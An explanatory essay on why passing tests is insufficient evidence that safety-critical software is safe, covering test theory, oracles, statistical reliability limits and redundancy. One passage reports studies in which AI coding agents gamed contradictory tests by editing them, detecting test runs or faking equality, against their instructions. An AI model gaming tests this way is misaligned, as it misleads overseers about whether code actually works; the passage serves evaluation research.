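# Testing as evidence that safety-critical software is safe, and why it is considered insufficient alone

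## What is being judged when software is called safe enough?

Software is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people. Such software runs in flight controls, reactor shutdown systems, pacemakers and car brakes. Developers test it heavily, but regulators and researchers have held for decades that passing tests alone does not justify trusting it.

How safe a system has to be depends on the risk that society will accept, which regulators usually decide. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, divides the remaining engineering work into making the system safe enough and demonstrating that it is. These tasks are separate because a system can be safe without anyone being able to show it.

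### Faults, failures and specifications

A *fault* is a defect in the program, whether or not anything ever triggers it. A *failure* is an event in which the running program does something it should not. If a programmer types the wrong comparison sign in a branch that handles a rare sensor reading, the program has a fault from then on, though it may never fail as a result. Usage varies between industries. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on system safety in large aircraft, calls a mistake in requirements, design or implementation an "error". It uses "failure" for malfunction as well as loss of function, so a computer fails if it sends a wrong command or stops sending commands.

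Both definitions use the word "should", so someone has to write down what the program should do. People judge the program against this *specification*, which states what it must and must not do. In testing, a *test oracle* is whatever determines whether a test's output is right. It might be an engineer with a table of expected values, or a second program that computes the same thing. Oracles can be weak. If the only check is whether the program crashed, a program that returns the wrong altitude without crashing will pass.

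*Verification* checks that a program meets its specification, while *validation* checks that the specification is the right one. Rushby (2013), in *The Challenge of High-Assurance Software*, illustrates the difference with an Airbus A340 that lost power on two engines near the end of a flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. The crew found some fuel tanks critically low and diverted to Amsterdam. Two computers managed the fuel, each with a backup, and the healthier of the two was meant to send its outputs to the aircraft's data bus, the shared line that carries messages between systems. Both computers had fault indications, and the selection logic chose the one that could no longer send data on the bus as the healthier. It also kept the backups inactive because the two computers had not both reported failure.

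Rushby classes this software as correct but imperfect because it met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong. A test that took its expected results from those requirements would have passed. Rushby traced every aircraft incident caused by software up to that time to flawed requirements rather than coding mistakes, but allowed that other industries might differ.

*Reliability* is the probability that a system delivers the service required of it. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, treat *safety* as the same kind of quantity, measured against a different set of requirements that covers only failures that would be dangerous where the software is used. A protection system that needlessly shuts down a reactor every month is unreliable and expensive, but it may be quite safe. One that runs without incident for thirty years and then fails to respond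 to the only real emergency is unsafe, despite its good record until then.

Strictly speaking, safety is a property of the whole system, such as an aircraft or a plant. Engineers work out what could go wrong in that system, derive requirements for the software, and then check whether the software meets them. "This software is safe" is shorthand for a longer claim about a system in a stated use. An *assurance case* is that longer claim written out, with the argument and evidence for it.

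### Why software fails at random moments

Code does not wear out the way metal fatigues or electrical contacts corrode. A program that fails on some input will fail again whenever exactly the same circumstances recur, until someone removes the fault. Some engineers conclude that a failure rate for software makes no sense, since a program is either right or wrong.

Littlewood's answer is that the fixed part is the fault, and the uncertain part is when the world will next supply an input that triggers it. Call the probability distribution of the inputs that a program meets in use its *operational profile*. Write $p(x)$ for the probability of input $x$ under that profile, and $F$ for the set of inputs on which the program fails. For a program that handles each input separately, the probability of failure on one execution is

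$$\theta = \sum_{x \in F} p(x).$$

Nothing random happens inside the program. All the chance is in $p$.

$\theta$ can therefore change without any change to the code. Littlewood points out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody can calculate a program's reliability under one profile from tests under a different one. Faults also differ greatly in how often they are triggered. In data from large IBM systems that Littlewood reproduces, about a third of the faults would each be triggered roughly once in 5,000 years of running, while faults in the most active class were triggered about every 19 months.

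Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object to the probabilistic view because the usual models assume the same chance of success on every run, which is not true of real programs. For example, a program that mishandles 29 February, if started at the beginning of 1 March 2016, could run for 35,040 hours without failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. Similarly, a program that keeps a counter may work 65,535 times and fail on the next run because the counter overflows.

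These examples weaken trust in any particular failure rate more than they weaken the idea of a failure rate. Littlewood's method already requires test conditions that represent real use, and four years without a leap day do not represent it. But to meet this requirement, the tester has to know that the date matters. Daniels and Tudor are right that it is very hard to list everything a program depends on in its surroundings, and a statistical claim does not account for anything the list omits.

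### Three claims that people confuse

Someone who reports that software "passed its tests" may have any of three quite different claims in mind.

**These runs succeeded.** This claim covers only past runs. Supporting it requires a record of what ran and on which version, and a reliable way to tell whether each run succeeded (a test oracle). The claim is evidence about other runs only if there is a reason to expect them to be similar.

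**The failure rate is below a stated number, with stated confidence.** For example, the claim might be fewer than one failure per thousand demands, with 99% confidence. In classical statistics, 99% confidence means that if the true rate were one in a thousand or worse, testing would produce results this good at most 1% of the time. This claim requires tests sampled from the operational profile, an oracle that catches every failure that counts, and a program that stays the same throughout. A repair can introduce a new fault, so Littlewood's cautious rule is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free running since the last fix. Even a very good result shows only that failure is rare under the operational profile.

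**No permitted input can cause a stated failure.** This claim covers inputs that nobody has ever tried. Testing can establish it only when there are few enough inputs to run them all. Otherwise someone has to reason about the program itself, in the strictest case with a mathematical proof that a machine checks. The method must also be *sound*, meaning that, given its stated assumptions, it never reports that a property holds when it does not. If a sound analyser reports no possible division by zero, the program cannot divide by zero under those assumptions, whereas an ordinary bug-finder that reports none may have missed one. The claim does not cover inputs outside the assumptions or failures that nobody wrote down.

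A claim about a rate and a claim about all inputs look hard to compare, but Bertolino and Strigini put them on one scale. Let $P_{perf}$ be the probability that the program contains no relevant fault at all, and let $\theta$ now be its probability of failure per execution if it does contain one. For independent executions, the probability of getting through $T$ of them without failure is

$$P_{surv}(T) = P_{perf} + (1 - P_{perf})(1-\theta)^T.$$

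As $T$ grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first stays where it is. So the length of service decides which kind of claim is worth having. Bertolino and Strigini work through some examples with $P_{perf}$ set to zero, so that everything rests on the rate:

- A reactor protection system that faces 60 demands in 30 years has a 94% chance of meeting them all if it fails once per thousand demands.
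- A fleet of 400 airliners makes 3.6 million flights in 30 years. At one failure per ten million flights, the chance of a clean record is only about 70%.
- A million cars make three billion trips in ten years. Even one failure per billion trips leaves a 5% chance of no failure.

For the airliners, being 90% sure that the software has no dangerous fault would be better than having demonstrated that one-in-ten-million rate. To justify the 90%, Bertolino and Strigini would want statistics on how often similar programs, built and checked in similar ways, turned out to be free of faults, but in 1998 they found that nobody was collecting suitable ones. They also warn that a high $P_{perf}$ doesn't show how bad the program is if it does have faults.

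### How low the targets are

Regulators and standards bodies express many safety targets as numbers. Some targets are a *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that a system fails to act correctly when called on. This suits equipment that mostly waits, such as an emergency shutdown system. Others are a failure rate per hour, which suits equipment that works continuously.

| Target applies to | Probability of failure on demand | Failures per hour |
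|---|---|---|
| Civil aircraft, each catastrophic failure condition | not used | on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |
| IEC 61508, safety integrity level 4 | ≥ 10⁻⁵ to < 10⁻⁴ | ≥ 10⁻⁹ to < 10⁻⁸ |
| IEC 61508, safety integrity level 3 | ≥ 10⁻⁴ to < 10⁻³ | ≥ 10⁻⁸ to < 10⁻⁷ |
| IEC 61508, safety integrity level 2 | ≥ 10⁻³ to < 10⁻² | ≥ 10⁻⁷ to < 10⁻⁶ |
| IEC 61508, safety integrity level 1 | ≥ 10⁻² to < 10⁻¹ | ≥ 10⁻⁶ to < 10⁻⁵ |
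| Nuclear reactor protection (Sizewell B, UK) | 10⁻³ | not used |

The aviation figure is an average per flight hour. A catastrophic failure condition would cause multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA wants each such condition to be so improbable that nobody expects it to occur in the whole working life of all aircraft of the type. No single failure may cause one, however improbable that failure is.

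The figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour comes from a target for accident rates. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aircraft systems caused about four accidents in every ten million flying hours, and the objective became fewer than one. Rule-makers then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. Dividing 10⁻⁷ per hour among them gives 10⁻⁹ each, a rate far too low for a test campaign to measure directly.

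IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, sets requirements for safety functions, such as closing a valve when pressure climbs too high. One set of requirements specifies what the function must do, and another specifies how likely it must be to work. The *safety integrity level*, or SIL, expresses the second, with level 4 the most demanding. The per-hour failure limits for each level count only dangerous failures.

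### What the standards require

In aviation, at least, a developer with a target of 10⁻⁹ does not have to show a software failure rate of that order.

The main document for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011 and which is identical to the European ED-12C. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), following it is an acceptable but not compulsory way to get software approved. The document sets out objectives, activities that would satisfy them, and the evidence that would show they have been satisfied. The number of objectives that apply depends on the software's level, which runs from A, where anomalous behaviour could be catastrophic, down to E, where it has no effect on safety. For the previous edition, DO-178B, Rushby counted 28 objectives at level D, 57 at C, 65 at B and 66 at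 A. The objectives cover matters such as documenting requirements, tracing code back to them, and testing thoroughly.

None of this yields a measured failure rate. Daniels and Tudor quote DO-178C's warning that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". The standard also gives no guidance on models that predict reliability from development data, on the grounds that the available models did not deserve confidence.

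IEC 61508 gives statistical evidence more weight. It recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly at SIL 4, and a non-binding annex tabulates how much failure-free operation would support each level. Bertolino and Strigini found that the standards of the 1990s mostly prescribed methods for avoiding defects and gave statistical evidence little or no role. They call it unjustifiable to infer that software has met a level's numerical target merely because its developers followed the practices listed for that level.

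The reason for prescribing activities is that complex systems have too many states to test, or states that nobody can fully list. The FAA observes that engineers used to find design mistakes by exhaustive tests and direct inspection, and that this may still work for simple systems. For complex ones, they rely instead on *development assurance*, which is planned, systematic work meant to give adequate confidence that people have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation.

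Rushby calls it the conundrum of the field how the extra work at level A lowers the probability of failure. Rushby suggests that the work raises confidence that the software is correct, which is a different kind of probability. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway grant that aviation software has a good safety record but find that little is known about whether the standards "work", or even what that would mean. Separately, in *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the unstated argument behind DO-178C as an assurance case. They could identify the evidence and the conclusions, but found it difficult to discern the warrants, the reasons why the evidence should support the conclusions.

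## Why can passed tests not rule out remaining faults?

At a conference on software engineering sponsored by the NATO Science Committee near Rome in October 1969, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." *Software Engineering Techniques* (Buxton and Randell, 1970) prints the remark directly after an exchange between Tony Hoare and Alan Perlis. Hoare had argued that exhaustive testing and testing by sampling are both futile. Perlis disagreed, saying that much of the complexity of programs was spurious and that a number of test cases, properly studied, would settle the matter without a proof of the algorithm. After Dijkstra's remark, Peter Lucas of IBM's Vienna laboratory described an error in how a compiler allocated storage. The compiler's writers and the product test had both missed it before a proof attempt exposed it.

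The following July, Dijkstra gave the reasoning in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970). Trying every computation that even a simple program can produce would take millions of years on the fastest machine. A random sample covers a negligible fraction of them and can miss whole classes of critical cases. Someone who treats the program as a black box, seeing only inputs and outputs, can only test it. Dijkstra concluded that people have to reason about the program's internal structure.

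That doesn't quite answer Perlis, who wanted the right tests and not all of them.

### A wrong program for every set of tests

Suppose a program passes a finite set of tests that omits at least one permitted input $x$. A second program could give a wrong answer for $x$ and run the first program for every other input. It would pass the same tests despite having a fault. Because the two programs' test results are identical, a tester cannot determine from them which program was tested.

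There are usually a great many such wrong programs. Say there are $n$ possible inputs and $m$ possible outputs, the specification allows exactly one output for each input, and the tester has tried $k$ inputs. The number of complete input-output tables that fit the results is

$$m^{\,n-k},$$

and only one of them is right. If a function takes one byte and returns one byte, and the tester has tried 255 of the 256 inputs, 256 tables still fit and 255 of them are wrong.

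Most of those tables correspond to programs that no sensible programmer would write, which is part of why testing works as well as it does. But programmers do write code that treats a few inputs specially, such as 29 February or a full buffer, and they sometimes get it wrong. An engineer who has loaded a beam with ten tonnes can infer that it will hold nine. Software is not continuous in this way, as Jackson points out in *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, so a successful test on one input does not by itself support any conclusion about a similar one.

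### How long it would take to try everything

At a billion tests a second, a function of one 32-bit number takes about 4 seconds to test exhaustively, since there are $2^{32}$, or 4.3 billion, inputs. A function of two such numbers takes 585 years. With three there are $2^{96}$ combinations, and testing them all takes about 2.5 trillion years, or 2.5 million years if a million machines share the work.

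Three numbers is a small input for a flight control program, and the calculation also assumes that the program stores no data between runs. If it does, its response depends on that data as well as the current input. A hundred bytes of stored data can take $2^{800}$ values. The program can't reach all of them, but the tester would have to try each input in every state the program can reach. The counter that overflows on the 65,536th run can cause a failure on an ordinary input, because the failure depends on the stored count. Jackson expects most systems to spend much of their time in operation with combinations of stored values that nobody tested and perhaps nobody considered during design.

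Even testing every possible input would not be exhaustive for a program with multiple threads (sequences of instructions running side by side), because the result can also depend on the order in which their steps run. Two threads of 10 steps each can interleave in 184,756 different orders, and two threads of 50 steps each can interleave in about $10^{29}$. The operating system usually chooses the order, so the same test with the same input can pass a thousand times and then fail.

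### When would a set of tests be a proof?

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) made Perlis's position precise in *Toward a theory of test data selection*. They proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors, and defined what "properly structured" means. They studied the *criterion*, the rule for deciding which sets of tests are good enough. For example, many different test sets satisfy the criterion "run every statement at least once".

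Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, restates the definitions in logic. Write $OK(d)$ if the program handles input $d$ correctly, $C(T)$ if the test set $T$ satisfies the criterion, and $S(T)$ if the program passes every test in $T$. A criterion is *reliable* if all the test sets that satisfy it give the same verdict:

$$C(T_1) \wedge C(T_2) \Rightarrow \big(S(T_1) \Leftrightarrow S(T_2)\big).$$

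It is *valid* if, whenever the program mishandles some input, at least one satisfying test set exposes a failure:

$$\neg OK(d) \Rightarrow \exists T\,\big(C(T) \wedge \neg S(T)\big).$$

If a criterion is both reliable and valid, passing any one test set that satisfies it proves the program correct. Suppose the program passed such a set but was wrong somewhere. Some other set satisfying the criterion would then make it fail, because the criterion is valid. But reliability means that all such sets give the same result, so the first set would have made it fail too, which contradicts the assumption that it passed.

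For example, a program meant to double a whole number might square it instead. Doubling and squaring give the same result only at 0 and 2. The criterion "test 0 or 2" is reliable, since every such test passes, but it is not valid. "Test any one number from 0 to 4" is valid but not reliable, because the verdict depends on which number is chosen. "Test a number greater than 2" is both, so a single test finds the fault. But only someone who already knows about the squaring can tell that this criterion is reliable and valid. If the program were wrong only at 1, testing numbers above 2 would give consistent results and never find the fault.

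According to Zhu, Hall and May's *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, Howden showed in 1976 that no computable test criterion is both reliable and valid, so no general procedure can produce conclusive test sets. Weyuker and Ostrand pointed out in 1980 that any criterion is either reliable or valid for any given program. However, a criterion that can never expose the program's fault still counts as reliable, because it always gives the same verdict.

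No procedure can find a finite, conclusive test set for every program, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. For any program $M$, we can write a program $Q$ that takes a number $n$, runs $M$ for $n$ steps, and outputs 1 if $M$ has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. If the specification requires 0 for every $n$, then $Q$ is correct exactly when $M$ never stops. Running $Q$ on a finite, conclusive test set would therefore show whether $M$ ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for all programs.

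Conclusive test sets exist. If $M$ stops at step 900, the single test $n = 900$ exposes the fault in $Q$, and if $M$ never stops, $Q$ is correct and any test set is conclusive. But no general method can find these sets. Howden's result also depends on an unlimited range of inputs. A real machine has finite memory, so in principle someone could test every input, but that would take the trillions of years mentioned earlier.

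### Where passed tests do amount to proof

Dijkstra's remark has exceptions. If a function has few enough inputs, keeps no stored data and behaves the same way every time, a tester with a correct oracle can rule out faults by running every input. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that Dijkstra discussed such cases. It adds that a tester can also limit the claim to the inputs tested. For example, testing a date routine correctly on every day within 10,000 years of today, about 7.3 million days, shows that it works for those dates.

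Knowledge about a program can reduce the number of tests needed to prove it correct. If a program is known to compute a polynomial of degree 3 or less, and the specification asks for such a polynomial, correct answers for four different inputs prove the program right, because two different such polynomials can't agree at four points. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) generalises this. If the program and the correct version both belong to a known finite set of programs, a finite number of tests is enough to show that they are equivalent.

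Gaudel, in *Testing can be formal, too*, built a whole theory of testing on this trade. It starts from a specification written as equations, such as "pushing an item onto a stack and then removing the top item gives back the original stack". The exhaustive test set contains every equation with every possible value filled in, and it is usually infinite. To cut it down, the tester adds assumptions about the program. A *uniformity hypothesis* on a range of inputs $D$ holds that if the program is right for one member of $D$, it is right for all of them:

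$$\forall t_0 \in D:\quad OK(t_0) \Rightarrow \forall t \in D,\ OK(t).$$

One test then covers the whole range. A *regularity hypothesis* is the assumption that if the program is right for all inputs up to a certain size, it is right for larger ones too.

Gaudel pairs each test set $T$ with its hypotheses $H$ and calls the pair *valid* if, given $H$, passing $T$ implies that the program meets the specification. Valid pairs range from minimal hypotheses with the exhaustive test set to the hypothesis that the program is correct with an empty test set. Every practical test plan falls between these extremes, so Gaudel argues that nobody should present a test set without its hypotheses.

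The method works on real software. It produced 254 tests for the door control of an automatic subway, of which 230 concerned the emergency stop, and some combined conditions that the certification process had not yet considered. In another experiment, Gaudel's colleagues ran five different sets of 282 tests on 1,345 *mutants* of a filtering procedure from a nuclear shutdown system. Each mutant was a copy of the code with a deliberately planted change. The sets rejected between 96.5% and 97.8% of the mutants, but the test results alone could not show whether each surviving mutant behaved exactly like the original or broke one of the hypotheses.

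### How could anyone justify the hypotheses?

A uniformity hypothesis is itself a claim about untested inputs. Bougé credits Weyuker and Ostrand with recognizing the central problem, which is that testers draw a conclusion about infinitely many inputs from tests on finitely many, so they must start with an assumption about infinitely many inputs. More tests can check that assumption only if testers make a further assumption.

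Evidence that passed tests cannot provide has to come from other sources. Gaudel (2017) concedes that if the system under test could be any "demonic system", there is no sensible way to test it. Some assumptions about the system are still reasonable, such as that the machine handles true-or-false values and bounded whole numbers correctly. A developer can check others by analysing the program text or using prior knowledge of the program's environment. *Formal Methods for Software Testing* describes explicitly stated assumptions as a guide to the extra proofs, tests or monitoring that a system needs.

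A tester might hypothesize that a train controller treats all speeds from 0 to 80 km/h alike, because the specification applies the same rule throughout. But the programmer may have added a branch for speeds below 5 km/h that the specification doesn't mention. Reading the code would reveal the branch. Establishing the hypothesis would require showing that no part of the code distinguishes speeds between 0 and 80 km/h and that the arithmetic stays within bounds throughout. This amounts to a proof about the program, in which the tests supply only the last step. Bougé likewise divides an ideal criterion into a part that needs proof and a part that needs only running the test cases. Hoare similarly suggested in Rome that tests could establish the base case of a proof by induction.

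So even with the theory, Dijkstra's remark still holds for anyone who has only the test results. Code coverage, which records how much of the program's text the tests ran, doesn't rule out remaining faults either. Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example that running all statements, or even all paths, is not usually enough.

### When the oracle is wrong

Testing also assumes that someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Gaudel lists cases where this is hard. In numerical analysis, people often run a program because nobody knows the answer. Testing a compiler requires checking that the output program does the same thing as the source program, and no general procedure can decide that. Checking an answer can be hard even when the specification is precise. For example, a program that stores the set {1, 2} as a list may correctly return either "1, 2" or "2, 1". The tester needs a comparison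 that ignores order, and if it comes from the program under test, it may be faulty too.

An oracle can reject right answers as well as accept wrong ones. Both happen in SWE-bench, a benchmark for AI systems that repair software. Each task supplies a real problem report from an open-source project and the code from that time, and the system must write a patch. The oracle is the set of tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. OpenAI selected 500 of the tasks for quality to form a subset called SWE-bench Verified.

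Some of these tests demand more than the problem report asks for. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) flags 117 of the 500 tasks for this, including 58% of those that annotators expected to take over an hour. Among the easiest tasks, the 30 best public submissions solved an average of 41% of the flagged ones and 93% of the rest. One would expect such a difference if the tests were rejecting sound patches, though some of it may come from flagged tasks being harder in other ways. OpenAI also had engineers review 138 tasks on which models gave inconsistent results, with at least six reviews per task. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the audit found tests tied to one implementation and tests of requirements missing from the problem report.

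### When the builder works towards the tests

How much a passed test proves depends on how likely a wrong program was to fail it. If correct programs always pass, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{1}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

If only one wrong program in twenty would pass the tests, a pass multiplies the odds that the program is correct by twenty. But if the builder sees the tests and keeps changing the code until it passes, nearly every program that is still wrong will pass too. The multiplier then falls towards one, and the pass gives almost no evidence that the program is correct.

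Builders produce many wrong programs that pass tests they cannot see. SWE-bench normally hides its deciding tests from the system, yet *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual check of 251 patches by one early system in which 12.75% were wrong but passed. In another study of three systems, an average of 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) attributes the weakness to grading that runs only the test files the developers changed for their fix, so a patch can break something else unnoticed.

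*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a way to strengthen a test suite. The method adds tests that run the code affected by the patch, then generates plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests and writes new tests to catch them. The strengthened suite rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, about one in five. That count is accurate only if the new tests are correct. An inspection of all 500 tasks before the main evaluation found 53 with new tests that were too closely tied to the reference solution, and the researchers revised or removed them.

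*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) studied how AI coding agents behave when they can see the tests. It altered the tests for existing tasks to contradict the written specification. In one task, the correct answer was 2 but a test required 3. The instructions told the agents to follow the specification, to stop and report faulty tests, and not to change them, so any pass meant that the agent had broken the rules. The benchmark used 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 shorter programming problems from LiveCodeBench, each in two versions.

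OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of the short problems with one wrong value. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected when it was being tested and returned the expected answer, or that counted calls so that the same input gave different outputs. In one case GPT-5 created a value that compared as equal to any text.

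These results show that deliberately wrong code can pass a test suite, but not how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because they come from 2025 models on tasks designed to tempt them. Cheating rates also depended heavily on the conditions. On the short problems with contradictory tests, changing the instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. Hiding the tests on the SWE-bench tasks brought cheating close to zero, but agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them and preserved legitimate performance, but did not prevent other kinds of cheating.

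A builder can also write correct code and poor tests. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 the specifications of three small services, such as a room-booking system, and had it write both the program and its tests, five times for each service. Separately, the researchers and two other AI models prepared 46 faulty versions. Each differed from a correct program by one local edit and passed the few tests that came with the specification, as the wrong programs in the counting argument did. The researchers wanted to know how many of these faulty versions further tests would catch.

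All 15 programs that the builder wrote passed the hidden tests, so there was no sign that it had fitted its code to the visible ones. But the builder's own tests caught only 85.1% of the planted faults, while a second copy of the same model caught 95.4%. The second copy worked from the specification, without the builder's conversation or tests, and saw the code only after writing a first set of tests. It did better on 11 faults, worse on one and equally well on 34 (p = 0.006). Typically the builder had handled a subtle interaction correctly but never tested it, so a later change could break it without any test failing. A verifier from another company, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught no more faults than the builder's own tests. With only one pair of models, that result may reflect the verifier's ability more than its independence. The second copy's advantage also came from two of the three services.

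The independent tests blocked 14 of the 15 correct programs when used as a release gate. Much of this came from the researchers' test harness, which called every test function without arguments, so tests that needed arguments failed on every program. One of the builders had pointed this out when it rejected the resulting bug reports. With the harness repaired, the tests still blocked eight correct programs, although only 0.7% of the tests were wrong about what the reference program should do.

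## How much failure-free testing would a numerical claim need?

Suppose testers have a perfect oracle, draw tests at random from the operational profile, and see the program pass every one. They can then estimate how rare failures are, though they still can't rule out faults.

Let $p$ be the failure probability per demand that they want to rule out. A program that fails with probability $p$ passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. To claim with confidence $C$ that the true figure is below $p$, they need enough tests to bring that probability down to $1-C$:

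$$(1-p)^n = 1-C \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

Claiming a failure rate of at most one in a thousand demands with 99% confidence requires $n$ = 4,603 failure-free tests, which take about a month at one test every ten minutes. If the test plan allows one failure, the same claim requires about 6,600 tests.

For small $p$, the formula comes to about $3/p$ tests at 95% confidence and $4.6/p$ at 99%. Ladkin (2015) tabulates these multiples for the levels of IEC 61508 in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% therefore takes only about 50% more testing, but each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes ten times as much. The same multiples apply to hours of continuous running. At 99% confidence, aviation's target of $10^{-9}$ per hour would take 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or about 525,000 years.

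### What a clean record predicts

If a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, how long will it probably go on? Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, answered this with Bayesian statistics, which start from a belief about the unknown failure rate $\lambda$ (the *prior*) and update it with the test results. To represent an observer who knows nothing, they treated all values of $\lambda$ as equally likely beforehand. A program with rate $\lambda$ survives $t_0$ hours with probability $e^{-\lambda t_0}$, so the updated distribution of $\lambda$ is $t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}$. Averaging over it gives the chance of surviving a further $t$ hours:

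$$P(T>t) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

At $t=t_0$ this probability is one half, so a system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running another thousand without failure. Its chance of running another ten thousand without failure is one in eleven.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is rather unrealistic, so they also tried the reverse calculation, working out what an observer must have believed before the test to conclude afterwards that the program meets its requirement. Suppose the requirement is an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the program has run for a thousand hours without failure. In their most favourable example, the observer already gave the program a 46% chance of surviving a million hours, and the test raised that to 50%. Nearly all the confidence came from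 the prior, which would need evidence of its own.

### Butler and Finelli's calculation

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined possible ways to shorten the testing. Their example was a system with a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ over a ten-hour flight, or $10^{-10}$ per hour, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours.

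Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for a failure. With one copy, the expected wait for a single failure is 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. With ten copies it is 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it is 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought that projects could rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive fault-tolerant system. Stopping at one failure also makes it hard to detect a system that misses the target. If the tester accepts only a 5% risk of rejecting a system that meets the target, a system with ten times the target failure rate will pass more than half the time. Waiting for three failures cuts that chance to about 1%, but takes 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

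The testing time also depends on how often the system receives an input. If it receives $K$ inputs per hour and fails on each with probability $p$, its chance of failing during a flight of $t$ hours is about $Kpt$. A flight control system that reads its sensors ten times a second handles 360,000 inputs in ten hours, so $p$ has to be below $2.78 \times 10^{-15}$. A system with fewer inputs has fewer chances to fail, and the tester can run those inputs faster than they would arrive in service. With a tenth of a second per test, Butler and Finelli's expected times to the first failure are:

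| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

So testing could in principle support an extreme claim about a system that acts once a month. This doesn't help with flight controls, whose designers can't slow the inputs down. Butler and Finelli add that slow systems usually do more work per input, and that checking each answer often takes longer than producing it.

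Computing has become far cheaper since 1993. A million simulators running in parallel could complete 4.6 billion hours of simulated flight in about six months. But the claim would then depend on how well the simulator reproduces real flight. If one real flight hour in a million contains a condition the simulator never produces, simulated flying alone can't support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million per hour.

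### Can the trend of past repairs fill the gap?

Developers normally repair a program when it fails, and the gaps between failures then tend to lengthen. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to those gaps to estimate how reliable the latest version is, without waiting for a long failure-free run.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data that Nagel and Skrivan (1982) had collected at Boeing for NASA. In that experiment, the logarithm of the failure rate fell in nearly a straight line as the number of corrected errors rose. A later NASA test of radar-tracking programs, *An experiment in software reliability*, found roughly the same pattern. One of Nagel and Skrivan's six programs failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.077% after the sixth. The fitted line is

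$$\ln p_k = 0.2358 - 1.415\,k,$$

where $p_k$ is the failure probability per input after $k$ repairs. Each repair cuts it about fourfold.

If the line continued, 23 repairs would bring the program to the flight control target. But the 23rd fault can be repaired only after it causes a failure, which would happen about once in $10^{14}$ inputs. At ten inputs a second, that takes 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Butler and Finelli also considered a much easier case, with one input a minute, testing at a thousand times real speed and a target of $10^{-9}$ per hour. The last fault would still take between 19 and 66 years to appear. All these figures assume that a line fitted to a handful of early repairs stays straight over many more.

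Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total running time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was about 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so the remaining faults are harder to find and each repair brings less improvement. A better model can't change this because it can't supply the missing evidence about rare failures.

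### Several versions and a vote

Engineers guard against hardware breakdowns by fitting duplicates. *N-version programming* applies the idea to software: separate teams write $N$ programs from the same specification, and the system acts on the majority's output. With three versions that each fail with probability $p$, independently of one another, the probability that at least two fail together is

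$$3p^2 - 2p^3 \approx 3p^2.$$

If $p$ is one in a million per execution, which about 4.6 million failure-free tests could support, the voted system fails about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, that is about $10^{-8}$ failures per hour.

Butler and Finelli pointed out that everything here depends on independence. Without it, the same three versions could have a system failure probability anywhere between zero and about one in a hundred per hour. For any two versions $A$ and $B$,

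$$P(A \wedge B) = P(A)P(B) + \big[P(A \wedge B) - P(A)P(B)\big],$$

and the bracket is zero only if they fail independently. Since the system fails whenever two versions do, its failure probability is at least $P(A \wedge B)$ for every pair. Showing by measurement that all of these are below $10^{-9}$ takes as long as testing a single program to that level.

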